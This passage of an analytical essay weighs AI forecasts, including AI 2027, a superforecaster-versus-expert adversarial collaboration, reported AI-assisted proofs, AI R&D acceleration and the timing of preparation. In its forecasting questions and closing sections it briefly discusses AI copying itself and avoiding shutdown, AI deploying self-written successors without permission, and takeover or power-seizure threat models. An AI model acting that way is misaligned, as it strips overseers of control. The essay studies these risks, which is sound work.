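Collier told Kokotajlo that the accuracy of his 2021 story made her take the frightening parts of *AI 2027* more seriously, and asked how much more seriously she should take them. He answered that the amount was certainly more than zero, but not unlimited. He suggested measuring a forecast's range in technological changes instead of years. His 2021 story covered the steps from predicting text to holding conversations, reasoning in writing and acting as agents. *AI 2027* was the harder forecast by that measure because it covers fewer years but more changes, including AI systems that learn continuously, very large teams of agents, entirely new designs and an intelligence explosion.

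How much an early success should persuade anyone also depends on what people who reject the later part of the story had expected. Suppose a reader gives the takeoff in *AI 2027* a 20% chance. She thinks the events of 2025 and early 2026 had an 80% chance of happening if the story is right about takeoff, and a 60% chance if it is wrong. After seeing them, she should raise her estimate to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.6} = 0.25$$

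So a nearly perfect start moves her only from 20% to 25%. If she had instead seen an event that had a 50% chance if the story's account of takeoff is right and a 5% chance otherwise, she should have moved to 71%. Better coding agents are weak evidence because many people who doubt that AI will soon take over AI research also expected them. A large speed-up of AI research is stronger evidence because the story's takeoff depends on it.

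People also exaggerate the scenarios' accuracy when they recall them. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander wrote of the 2021 story that Kokotajlo "got it all right", before adding that this was not literally true and listing some misses. Alexander also helped write *AI 2027*, so he was not a neutral judge. In a footnote to that scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland cite the 2021 story's successes, including chip export controls and training runs costing $100 million, without mentioning the propaganda or the divided internet. When Plan A came out, Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) recalled that *AI 2027* had predicted the rise of coding agents in early 2026. That prediction was correct, but what the scenario predicted for China a few months later was wrong, and people are much less likely to mention it.

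Readers also remember scenarios selectively. If thirty people had written stories like Kokotajlo's in 2021, at least one would probably have turned out fairly accurate by luck, and people would now be discussing that one. But Kokotajlo was broadly right about the direction of AI twice, which is harder to attribute to luck. His forecasts of AI capabilities two or three years ahead therefore deserve more weight than most people's. He has been much less accurate about how governments will respond to AI, and whether Americans without jobs receive a dividend in 2037 would depend mostly on that response.

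## What the AI systems of 2025 and 2026 have revealed about later stages

The dispute over Kokotajlo's account of the 2030s may not shrink as AI improves and more evidence arrives. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people on both sides of a similar dispute which near-term events would change their minds about the long run, and found that hardly any of the events listed would change them much.

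### Which milestones would change minds

Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well. The sceptics were nine superforecasters from the institute's earlier tournament and two experts. Over eight weeks the participants read background material, argued on a forum, and held regular video calls with someone from the other side, in which each had to summarise the other's view.

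The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median concerned participant's estimate fell from 25% to 20%, but half of those who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously that spring. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap.

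Participants and staff came up with about 250 events that might change somebody's mind, and the researchers turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. Those two answers determine a third. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 35% chance that AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. If that happened, she would raise her estimate to 28%. To be consistent, she must lower it to 15.7% if it doesn't happen, because

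$$0.35 \times 28\% + 0.65 \times 15.7\% \approx 20\%$$

The value of a question is how far she expects the answer to move her. If an answer moves her from probability *p* to probability *q*, the gain is

$$q \log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

and the value is the average gain over both answers, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. The researchers compared this with the value of an oracle that would simply tell her whether the catastrophe will happen. In the example, the question about copying and shutdown is worth about 2% of the oracle. That is close to the best that any question with a 2030 deadline achieved for the typical concerned participant.

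The table gives median answers to some of the questions. Each figure is a separate median, so the figures in a row may not be exactly consistent with each other.

| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk estimate (if it happens / if not) | Sceptics' risk estimate (if it happens / if not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
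| Three of five named AI alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| The US economy grows by at least 4% a year on average from 2023 | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

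The question of what METR would find was the best one for bringing the groups together. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48. Much of that reduction comes from the case in which METR finds nothing and the concerned group becomes slightly less concerned.

The sceptics were less stubborn than the figure suggests. Someone who gives a catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently think she is more than 10% likely to raise that estimate to 1% later, since that alone would put her present estimate above 0.1%. So people this confident must expect the answers to most questions to barely change their estimates. If METR did find the dangerous abilities, the median sceptic would raise her estimate tenfold, but it would still be far below the concerned group's. Nobody asked how estimates would change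 if several such events occurred together.

It is also doubtful that people can predict how they will react to AI milestones. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on a question about two increasingly deadly AI accidents, their median estimate of the risk after such accidents was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, lower than their median if no accidents happened. They also expected new AI policies to affect their estimates only slightly, yet some lowered their estimates substantially during the project because politicians had begun to pay attention. Milestones may therefore change minds more than these forecasters thought.

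Among the questions with a 2030 deadline, the sceptics would learn most from whether other superforecasters changed their minds, and the concerned group from whether alignment researchers did. The median sceptic said it would make no difference if alignment researchers became less worried. A milestone can hardly settle the dispute if each side waits for its own experts to interpret it.

### A milestone that came early

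AI has since reached one of these milestones, more than three years before the deadline. The institute had asked whether an AI system would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or any unsolved problem on Hilbert's list or the Millennium Prize list. In September 2026 OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is on the Millennium list. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. That problem is on both lists, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

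The rules required a panel to agree that somebody had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI system. Alpöge has said that he directed the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Given that account, a panel would very likely agree that the requirement was met.

The sceptics had given this event a 20% chance and the concerned group 10%, so the sceptics get the better Brier score, 0.64 against 0.81. But neither group had expected this major achievement in AI to do much to resolve their dispute. They expected that the median sceptic's risk estimate would hardly change and that the concerned group would, if anything, become slightly less worried.

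The timing surprised people who follow AI closely. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050.

People also disagree about what the result means. Yudkowsky wrote that it was the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compared the announcement to a private company saying it had produced a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Understanding AI also considers the opposite possibility, that the ability to solve such problems does not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so the same AI might struggle to plan a wedding.

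Both readings are possible because the people making them had not agreed beforehand on what a proof would imply. The institute's 22 forecasters did write down their expectations, and on this milestone the two groups nearly agreed with each other but disagreed with Yudkowsky.

### AI research at Anthropic and Google

A fast takeoff depends mostly on one intermediate capability, the automation of AI research. The institute's forecasters considered an extreme version, in which an AI, without being asked, writes software that is better than the AI at writing AI software and deploys it without permission. By late 2026 a milder version had arrived, in which AI does a growing share of the research under human direction.

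Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and deciding who "led" a piece of research requires judgement, so the rise is probably more informative than the 26% figure itself.

The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a test in which Anthropic compared Claude's choices about what to do next with those of human researchers at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The results are relevant to research taste, which is central to Lifland's model of takeoff.

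The effect of all this on the pace of progress is harder to establish. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but it did not yet think the pace had doubled. METR read both the public report and a private version and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR estimates that the pace of progress has roughly doubled, based on Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, these scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR is confident that faster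 growth in the computing power used for training was not the cause.

Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Their reports came partly from informal polls, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them. But a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a much smaller gain for the company. If AI makes a share *s* of the work *m* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job becomes

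$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/m}$$

times as fast. If AI made 52% of the work 12 times as fast, research as a whole would go 1.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 52% instantly, the whole would go only 2.1 times as fast. Much more acceleration would require AI to take over work that people still do, or to make better use of the company's computing power. The employees' figure cannot show how soon that will happen.

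In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant overall acceleration of AI research. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the company's report on its model Gemini 4 Argon. The finding came from a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but people still had to contribute to about 88% of changes. The share of code changes that staff delegated entirely to AI agents rose only from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

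Google's index of its models' abilities, which combines 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before then. That is about 30% faster, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, so the data neither establish an acceleration nor rule out a modest one.

Google's leaders sounded much less cautious. In the week of the October report, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create their successors. In late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind said AI's help in building better AI was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. Google may have sped up since September, or its leaders may have been counting help that was judged too small or uncertain in the report to call an acceleration.

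AI writes most of the code at both companies, so that milestone, which sounded dramatic a few years ago, is weak evidence of how fast research is moving. The apparent speed also depends on which models people look at. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* points out that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could still argue that the rate of progress had not changed since 2024, apart from a single jump. The acceleration becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. An outsider waiting for a milestone may therefore learn of it months after the company does.

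### More code than products

Outside the AI companies, the effects on the economy have been much smaller. Demirer, Musolff and Yang, whose study MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but raised the number of software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match.

The formula for research also illustrates this gap. If coding made up 36% of the work of releasing a product and became 2.8 times as fast, releases would rise by about 30%. If coding took no time at all, they would rise by only 56%, because people would still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade somebody to use it. The example assumes that these other tasks don't get faster. They may, but only if AI or the companies using it get better at them.

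The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised American output by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the effects of the stock market boom included. Most of this gain would have happened even if AI had so far been useless, because it comes from investors spending money and feeling richer. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".

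Employment has changed even less clearly. HRD America reported that American unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although hiring had stalled and payrolls fell by 6,000 that month. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, whereas American employers lay off or dismiss well over a million people in an ordinary month. Goldman also estimates that construction employment tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above trend. Some companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may stop hiring without announcing it.

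These figures show a long lag between what AI can do and what it has done to the economy. They are only weak evidence against a fast takeoff, because Yudkowsky predicted an ordinary economy right up to the decisive system, and people who expect AI to spread over decades also predict an ordinary economy in 2026. They are stronger evidence against the view that AI able to write most software would already have transformed the economy.

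The adoption lag may also shrink. In 2026 companies had to reorganise their work around systems that needed instructions and checking. An AI system that could join a company as a new employee does, learn the job and correct its own mistakes would require less reorganisation. Nobody can measure how quickly companies would adopt such a system by studying their slow adoption of present ones.

### Shorter timelines and normal technology

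The evidence from Anthropic greatly changed forecasts of dates. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues had moved their timelines only slightly earlier, though better evidence made them somewhat more confident. In November they made a much larger change, forecasting that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive in 2027. Previously, even the author who expected it soonest had given it only even odds of arriving before 2029.

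Others had been further off. According to Zvi, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. In interviews for a report by the firm Gladstone AI, specialists at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said that full self-improvement would begin within 3 to 12 months if governments did not intervene. These specialists know more about unreleased systems than outsiders do, but their companies' value depends partly on such expectations.

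By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can stay in control of it. They distinguish inventing AI methods from developing useful products and from adopting those products. Even if invention is fast, adoption can move only as fast as people, organisations and laws change. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric motors barely affected productivity statistics, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and ways of working.

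The 2026 evidence on adoption fits the view in *AI as Normal Technology* well. The median expert in the LEAP survey likewise compared AI's influence by 2040 with electricity's. But the paper also needs to answer the claim that AI will soon do AI research by itself, since research inside a single company does not have to wait for the rest of society to adapt.

Narayanan and Kapoor's team has tested that claim directly. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how the team obtained the main research questions from two unpublished AI papers. They gave leading AI agents these questions, thousands of dollars' worth of AI use and computing power, and six days to write their own papers. The researchers who wrote the original papers reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both.

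The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but abandoned these after trying them on poor or artificial data. They dropped their most ambitious aims within the first day and never fundamentally changed course. When their own automated reviews found problems, they mostly added caveats. Both finished with hours left and more than half of their budget for AI use unspent.

The test is closer to real research than most benchmarks, because the agents could not have seen the answers. But it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew they were reading AI-written work and may have preferred their own approach. METR's results are compatible with it, because METR measured progress on fairly well-specified tasks and found that most of the acceleration came from people using AI as an assistant. AI could double the pace of a company's research that way and still fail when left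 alone with an open question for six days.

The dispute between the two camps therefore depends mostly on how long that failure will last. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar point in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen for the magazine Asterisk in November 2025. The five agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until what they called strong AGI arrived, and that strong AGI would not be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it in the near future. They expected AI to saturate most existing benchmarks soon, so high scores alone would not show who was right.

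Because of this agreement, milestones are more useful for judging between these two camps than they were for judging between the institute's two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor have accepted that their description could stop applying if agents start to pass tests like the one with the unpublished papers and then run whole research programmes without help. If agents keep failing such tests into the 2030s while their benchmark scores rise, Kokotajlo and Lifland will have been wrong about the speed of takeoff. Neither result would settle what society will be like afterwards.

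### Who holds power and how people live

The institute's two groups of forecasters agreed about what AI would be able to do by 2100 but not about what would follow. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important domains by then, and the concerned group's median was 88%. But when the researchers asked by what year AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future, the concerned group's median was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics therefore expected people to stay in charge for centuries after AI had surpassed them in most of these domains.

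The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* lists the reason for this gap among the questions that need more research. It also raises but does not answer the question of how much to trust a group's forecasts for 2100 if that group turns out to be right about AI in 2030. If powerful AI arrived early, the sceptics would be wrong about the timing, but they could still hold that people would keep control of it.

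The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes Anthropic's scenarios for what comes next, including one in which only computing power limits AI's self-improvement. Anthropic says that whether anyone could keep AI aligned with human intentions in that scenario is "something we are least certain about". Freeman's claim about the owners of robots, who include Anthropic, depends on whether people can keep AI aligned in this way.

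The events of 2026 show who has had power so far. METR could study Anthropic's research because the company invited it in, and the company then decided which findings to make public. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said that revealing what drives the acceleration could give others a plan for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but withholding the information leaves voters and most politicians to judge the speed of AI research without the best evidence. In September, while Anthropic was speeding up, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, but President Trump did not, and a member of Congress announced a bill to ban self-improving AI.

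In 2026, a few companies held most of the relevant knowledge, and governments could probably still have stopped them but had not agreed to do so. Showing that either fact will hold later would take a separate argument. Governments might act once they see stronger systems, or they might find that they depend on the companies too much to try.

The same is true of ownership. Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market in the week of the Riemann proof, so people with savings can now buy shares in a company that owns some of the most capable machines. Freeman would presumably welcome this. But many Americans own no shares, and we cannot tell from the listing whether shareholders will keep their rights if AI does most of the work. AI also has not yet replaced enough workers for economists to tell whether labour's share of income will collapse.

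Mathematicians have an early example of how people might rely on more capable minds. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which computers can check each step. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* reports that two independent groups confirmed it the next day. The Oxford mathematician James Maynard noted that no human yet fully understands it. Hanson had thought people would be able to grasp a superhuman mind's ideas and Vinge had doubted it, but mathematicians can rely on this result before anyone knows who was right, because a proof has a definite standard of correctness. If an AI system proposed a tax law or a treaty that nobody fully understood, people would have no comparable way to check it and would have to decide whether to trust the system.

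Most people's working lives have not yet changed enough to distinguish the competing forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to keep their jobs and increasingly spend their time supervising AI. Anthropic researchers who direct AI assistants already work somewhat like this. But *AI 2027* also describes a period in which people who can manage teams of AI systems do very well, shortly before those systems no longer need managers.

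## When to wait for intermediate capabilities and when not to

Since the evidence available in 2026 fits several competing forecasts, people may want to put off choosing between them. AI strategy researchers call this punting, which means leaving a question to later people or AI systems who will be better placed to answer it. Everyone punts on some questions. For example, no government has written traffic laws for cities on Mars. People disagree about how many questions about society after transformative AI they can safely leave this way. The answer depends on what they would learn by waiting and whether they would learn it in time to act on it.

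### Hanson's case for waiting

Hanson, who described the economy of copied minds, has long argued that most work on the dangers of AI comes too early. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, he said that AI would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but probably not yet. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war, social media addiction and police invasions of privacy. Those people knew nothing about the technologies or the institutions that would surround those technologies, so training experts on nuclear war would have helped nobody. He also worried that if warnings came too early, the public would learn to ignore later ones.

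Hanson sees little point in planning how to control AI systems before seeing in detail how they do tasks where losing control matters, because he thinks people usually anticipate problems well only when they have a concrete design in front of them. His *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022) gives the example of a taxi firm whose AI system schedules its cars. If the system stopped sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. Investors also have long experience with managers who stop obeying them, as governments do with generals.

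Hanson's other argument is that a donor who invests today instead of paying for analysis can pay for more analysis later. At 5% a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century, and in 2019 Hanson thought human-level AI was probably at least a century away. In two years it grows to only $1.1 million, so anyone who expects AI to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027 has almost no financial reason to wait.

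Falling prices are a better reason to save the money. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and Will MacAskill, reports that the price of running a language model of a given ability fell 500-fold in less than three years. If AI systems can do useful research on how society should handle AI, a donor who waits even briefly will get far more of that research for the same money.

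Hanson accepted that one scenario would justify starting early. If AI appeared suddenly and fully formed, and no one could influence it afterward, people would have to act beforehand without knowing how long they had. If the average wait were two centuries and the chance were the same every year, the chance of it happening next year would be 0.5%, which he thought high enough to do something about. He considered this scenario unlikely, as he had in his debate with Yudkowsky, and pointed out that the best locomotives had become faster and more efficient fairly smoothly. In 2022 he asked why people who had stopped expecting a sudden takeoff still considered AI so urgent.

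One answer is that even smooth progress can be too fast for a government that needs two years to pass a law. Hanson's scenario also assumed that AI's abilities would not grow faster than customers could put them to good use. In programming, they apparently have grown faster, since AI has raised coding activity far more than the number of finished products.

Hanson's demand for concrete detail is harder to dismiss, but it justifies much less waiting in 2026 than it did in 2019. Companies now sell capable AI systems on known terms, and researchers can study how these systems fail. By Hanson's standard, people can usefully work on controlling systems like these. His standard is still a reason against detailed plans for systems whose design nobody has seen.

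### Nearsightedness and later help from AI

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord compared planning for the distant future to being nearsighted, because the further off a threat is, the harder it is to make out. Someone who spends ten years on AI safety may find that she picked the wrong danger or the wrong part of AI, or that other researchers would have solved her problem anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that research on a specific risk was worth less than a tenth as much in 2014 as it would be later.

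He also gave several reasons for doing other kinds of work early. If people are heading in the wrong direction, they gain more from changing course sooner. Someone who acquires skills or political influence early can use them for longer. An hour spent recruiting people might produce a hundred hours of work in later years. Some research has to be done in stages, so adding researchers at the end can't make up for a late start. Ord therefore recommended building up people, money and knowledge first and leaving most research on specific risks to later decades.

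This advice depended on how much time was left. Ord cited a survey in which the median AI expert gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040, and he expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away. If that risk is now only a few years away, his reasoning supports doing now much of the specific work he wanted people to leave until later. The threat would be close enough to see fairly well, and a student who begins a five-year degree might finish too late to help.

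*Which questions can’t we punt?* (2026), a post by researchers at Forethought, gives a newer reason to wait. The researchers expect AI to eventually multiply people's capacity for AI strategy research by a hundred. They guess this will take about five years, though it could take anywhere from 1.5 to 15. Work done today on a question that doesn't need an answer before then would add little to the total research on it. They therefore want most strategy research to help with decisions that people must make sooner.

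A hundredfold increase could happen quite quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI's total research effort would grow at least 25-fold a year if current trends lasted until it matched the human effort. From that point, AI would be doing a hundred times as much research as people after

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 25} \approx 1.4 \text{ years}$$

This is a measure of effort, and a hundred times as much effort may not produce much better judgement about politics or ethics. But it is a reason someone might hesitate to spend the next two years on a question about the 2040s.

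The Forethought researchers also propose a foresight horizon, a distance beyond which people should mostly not try to plan. They would look at what might happen until the world economy has grown a hundredfold, but not much further. They don't trust conclusions reached by choosing a distant goal and working backwards to what to do today, which is possible in principle but means reasoning through several eras that each offer a vast number of options. They accept that the distant limit of AI is sometimes easier to think about than the stages on the way, as with Bostrom's traveller, but they want researchers to work on the stages anyway because people will soon have to deal with them.

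Their argument assumes that small transformations usually happen before the corresponding big ones. They acknowledge that in a very fast takeoff superintelligence might arrive before AI had given strategy researchers much help.

### How well AI systems forecast

Forecasting is one of the few skills on which people can score AI systems before trusting them with questions like these. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on its test, which uses questions about events that have not happened yet. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of analyses by the forecasting platform Metaculus, the institute's October 2025 trend line had projected parity in November 2026, about four months later.

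One weakness of the comparison is that the superforecasters last took the test in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets improving AI systems against a fixed human result. Good Judgment sells forecasts by superforecasters, so it has an interest in the matter, but the institute itself says that its comparison becomes less reliable over time.

Live contests avoid this problem, and their results are similar. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that in September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) describes a contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a difference small enough to be due to chance, compared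 with 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still did better than every individual AI system.

AI forecasts are also far cheaper. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast by superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI produces a forecast in ten minutes for a few dollars. For questions about the next few months, waiting for AI systems to do the forecasting would have been a good choice.

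Questions about society after transformative AI are different. Scott Alexander's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) lists several types of question on which nobody has yet shown that AI systems match the best human forecasters. One is the conditional forecast, which governments need most because they want to know what will happen if they adopt a policy. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones.

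Even an accurate conditional forecast may not show what effect a policy would have. Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that the economy will be weak if the opposition wins the next election. The opposition may win because the economy is already weak, in which case the forecast is no reason to vote against them. The institute is studying such cases with Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilisation. Researchers can't rerun a country's history, but they can load a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times.

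AI systems are also poor at forecasting AI. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year, but AI soon solved two. If a government had asked such systems how long it could safely wait, they might have given too long an estimate.

Nobody knows how well AI systems forecast over decades, because capable ones haven't existed for long enough. It would help to take a system with no information from after, say, 1990 and test its forecasts of the years that followed. But instructing a present model to ignore later information doesn't work. The Metaculus review cites an experiment in which the Brier scores of models told to ignore the answers differed by 52% from those of models that didn't have them.

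Waiting may also fail to make the future clearer if the remaining questions are the hard ones. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that forecasters earned their reputations when the main uncertainty about AI was technical. Politics, the economy and culture now matter more to how AI will go, and forecasters have a worse record on them. Waiting still helps with politics, because it is easier to predict an election next month than one in ten years. But political forecasts are unlikely to improve as reliably as forecasts of coding ability did.

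### Evidence that arrives too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described the general problem with waiting, now called the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects. By the time the effects are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time air pollution and traffic were obvious problems, millions of people lived in places they could hardly leave without driving.

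Waiting for intermediate capabilities can work only if there is a period when people can already see the effects and still do something about them. A slow takeoff makes such a period more likely but doesn't guarantee one, since cars spread over decades without one. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that people can easily correct if they turn out to be wrong.

In January 2025, an international panel of experts described a similar problem for governments in the *International AI Safety Report*, which calls it the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on weak evidence may adopt unnecessary or ineffective measures, but waiting for strong evidence may leave them unprepared when AI suddenly improves. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor acting early, and compare waiting to putting off buying home insurance until smoke is coming under the kitchen door, when it is too late.

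The comparison with insurance works well for precautions that require little sacrifice, and they argue that this describes much of the preparation they recommend, even if AI never takes over AI research. The comparison is less helpful for a measure such as a halt to AI development, which needs better evidence because it would delay cures and economic growth for everybody. But certainty about timing is too much to require. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that there isn't enough evidence to say when AI will transform the world and that people should plan for a wide range of dates.

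People may also have too little time to think about evidence that arrives before the deadline. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of the century after 1925 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, believed that they would have chosen a much riskier course if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours.

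### A toy case

A simple calculation shows how accuracy and lateness pull against each other. Suppose two futures are equally likely, and each calls for a different policy. The right policy pays 10 and the wrong one pays 0. Someone who chooses now has to guess, so she earns 5 on average. She can instead wait for a milestone that identifies the right future with probability *q*. But there is a chance *r* that the milestone comes too late for her to act, in which case she earns nothing. On average, waiting earns

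$$10q(1-r)$$

With *q* at 0.8, she earns 7.2 by waiting if *r* is 0.1, and only 2.4 if *r* is 0.7. Waiting is better than guessing when

$$r < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

which is 37.5% for a milestone with 80% accuracy. Even a perfect milestone is not worth waiting for if it has more than a 50% chance of coming too late.

Suppose *r* is 0.7 in a fast takeoff and 0.1 in a slow one. Then she should wait only if she thinks the chance of a fast takeoff is below about 46%. The payoffs are invented, so the exact threshold isn't meaningful. But well-informed people's estimates of that chance fall on both sides of such a threshold, so they could reasonably disagree about waiting even if they agreed about everything else.

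Collingridge's advice gives her a better option. Suppose she can guess now and switch policies later, and switching reduces her payoff by 2. If the milestone comes in time, there is a 50% chance she will need to switch, so her average payoff is 8 minus 1, or 7. If it comes too late, she keeps her original guess, which still earns 5 on average.

| Average payoff with a milestone that is 80% accurate | 10% chance it is too late | 70% chance it is too late |
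|---|---|---|
| Choose now and never change | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Wait for the milestone | 7.2 | 2.4 |
| Choose now and switch later if necessary | 6.8 | 5.6 |

Acting now and correcting later is nearly as good as waiting when the milestone usually arrives on time, and much better when it is usually late. Freeman's advice that employees should own shares in their firms fits this approach, because employees can sell the shares if machines never replace many workers. They would have lost little except the chance to invest in something else.

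Waiting looks worse if she already thinks one future is 80% likely, because choosing at once earns 8 and a milestone with 80% accuracy can't improve on that. It looks better if the futures are equally likely again but the wrong policy does harm, losing her 10. Guessing then earns nothing on average, while waiting earns 6(1 − *r*), which is 1.8 even when the milestone has a 70% chance of being late. The risk of such harm is the best argument for delaying a drastic policy that nobody can undo, such as a law that permanently fixes which companies may build advanced AI.

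### Decisions that people cannot leave until later

MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that people should leave many problems until later. For example, a chemist who searches by hand for new drugs makes little difference if AI will soon search much faster. They would also put off most preparation for advanced nanotechnology. But they disagree that people need only solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and can then ask a superintelligent AI to handle the rest.

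Some problems will arrive before the AI that could help solve them. For example, a politician or the head of a company could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country. If they succeeded, they would control the later superintelligence and would be unlikely to ask it how to give the power back. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this danger probably comes earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since it is easier for an AI to help powerful people than to defeat everyone.

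Some opportunities will also disappear before AI can help much. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect countries to make major new agreements about outer space by around 2027. The last significant agreement has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. If the new ones last as long, diplomats who know little about what AI can do may decide who will own the minerals in asteroids once machines can mine them.

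Other preparations take a long time. Countries can spend years negotiating a treaty, and superintelligent advice might not speed them up much. Politicians and chief executives usually hold office for years, so voters and company boards may already be choosing the people who will be in charge when the strongest systems arrive. A commenter on the Forethought post gives the example of monitoring for new diseases. Governments have to build laboratories and hire staff for this, and more intelligence can't make up for starting late.

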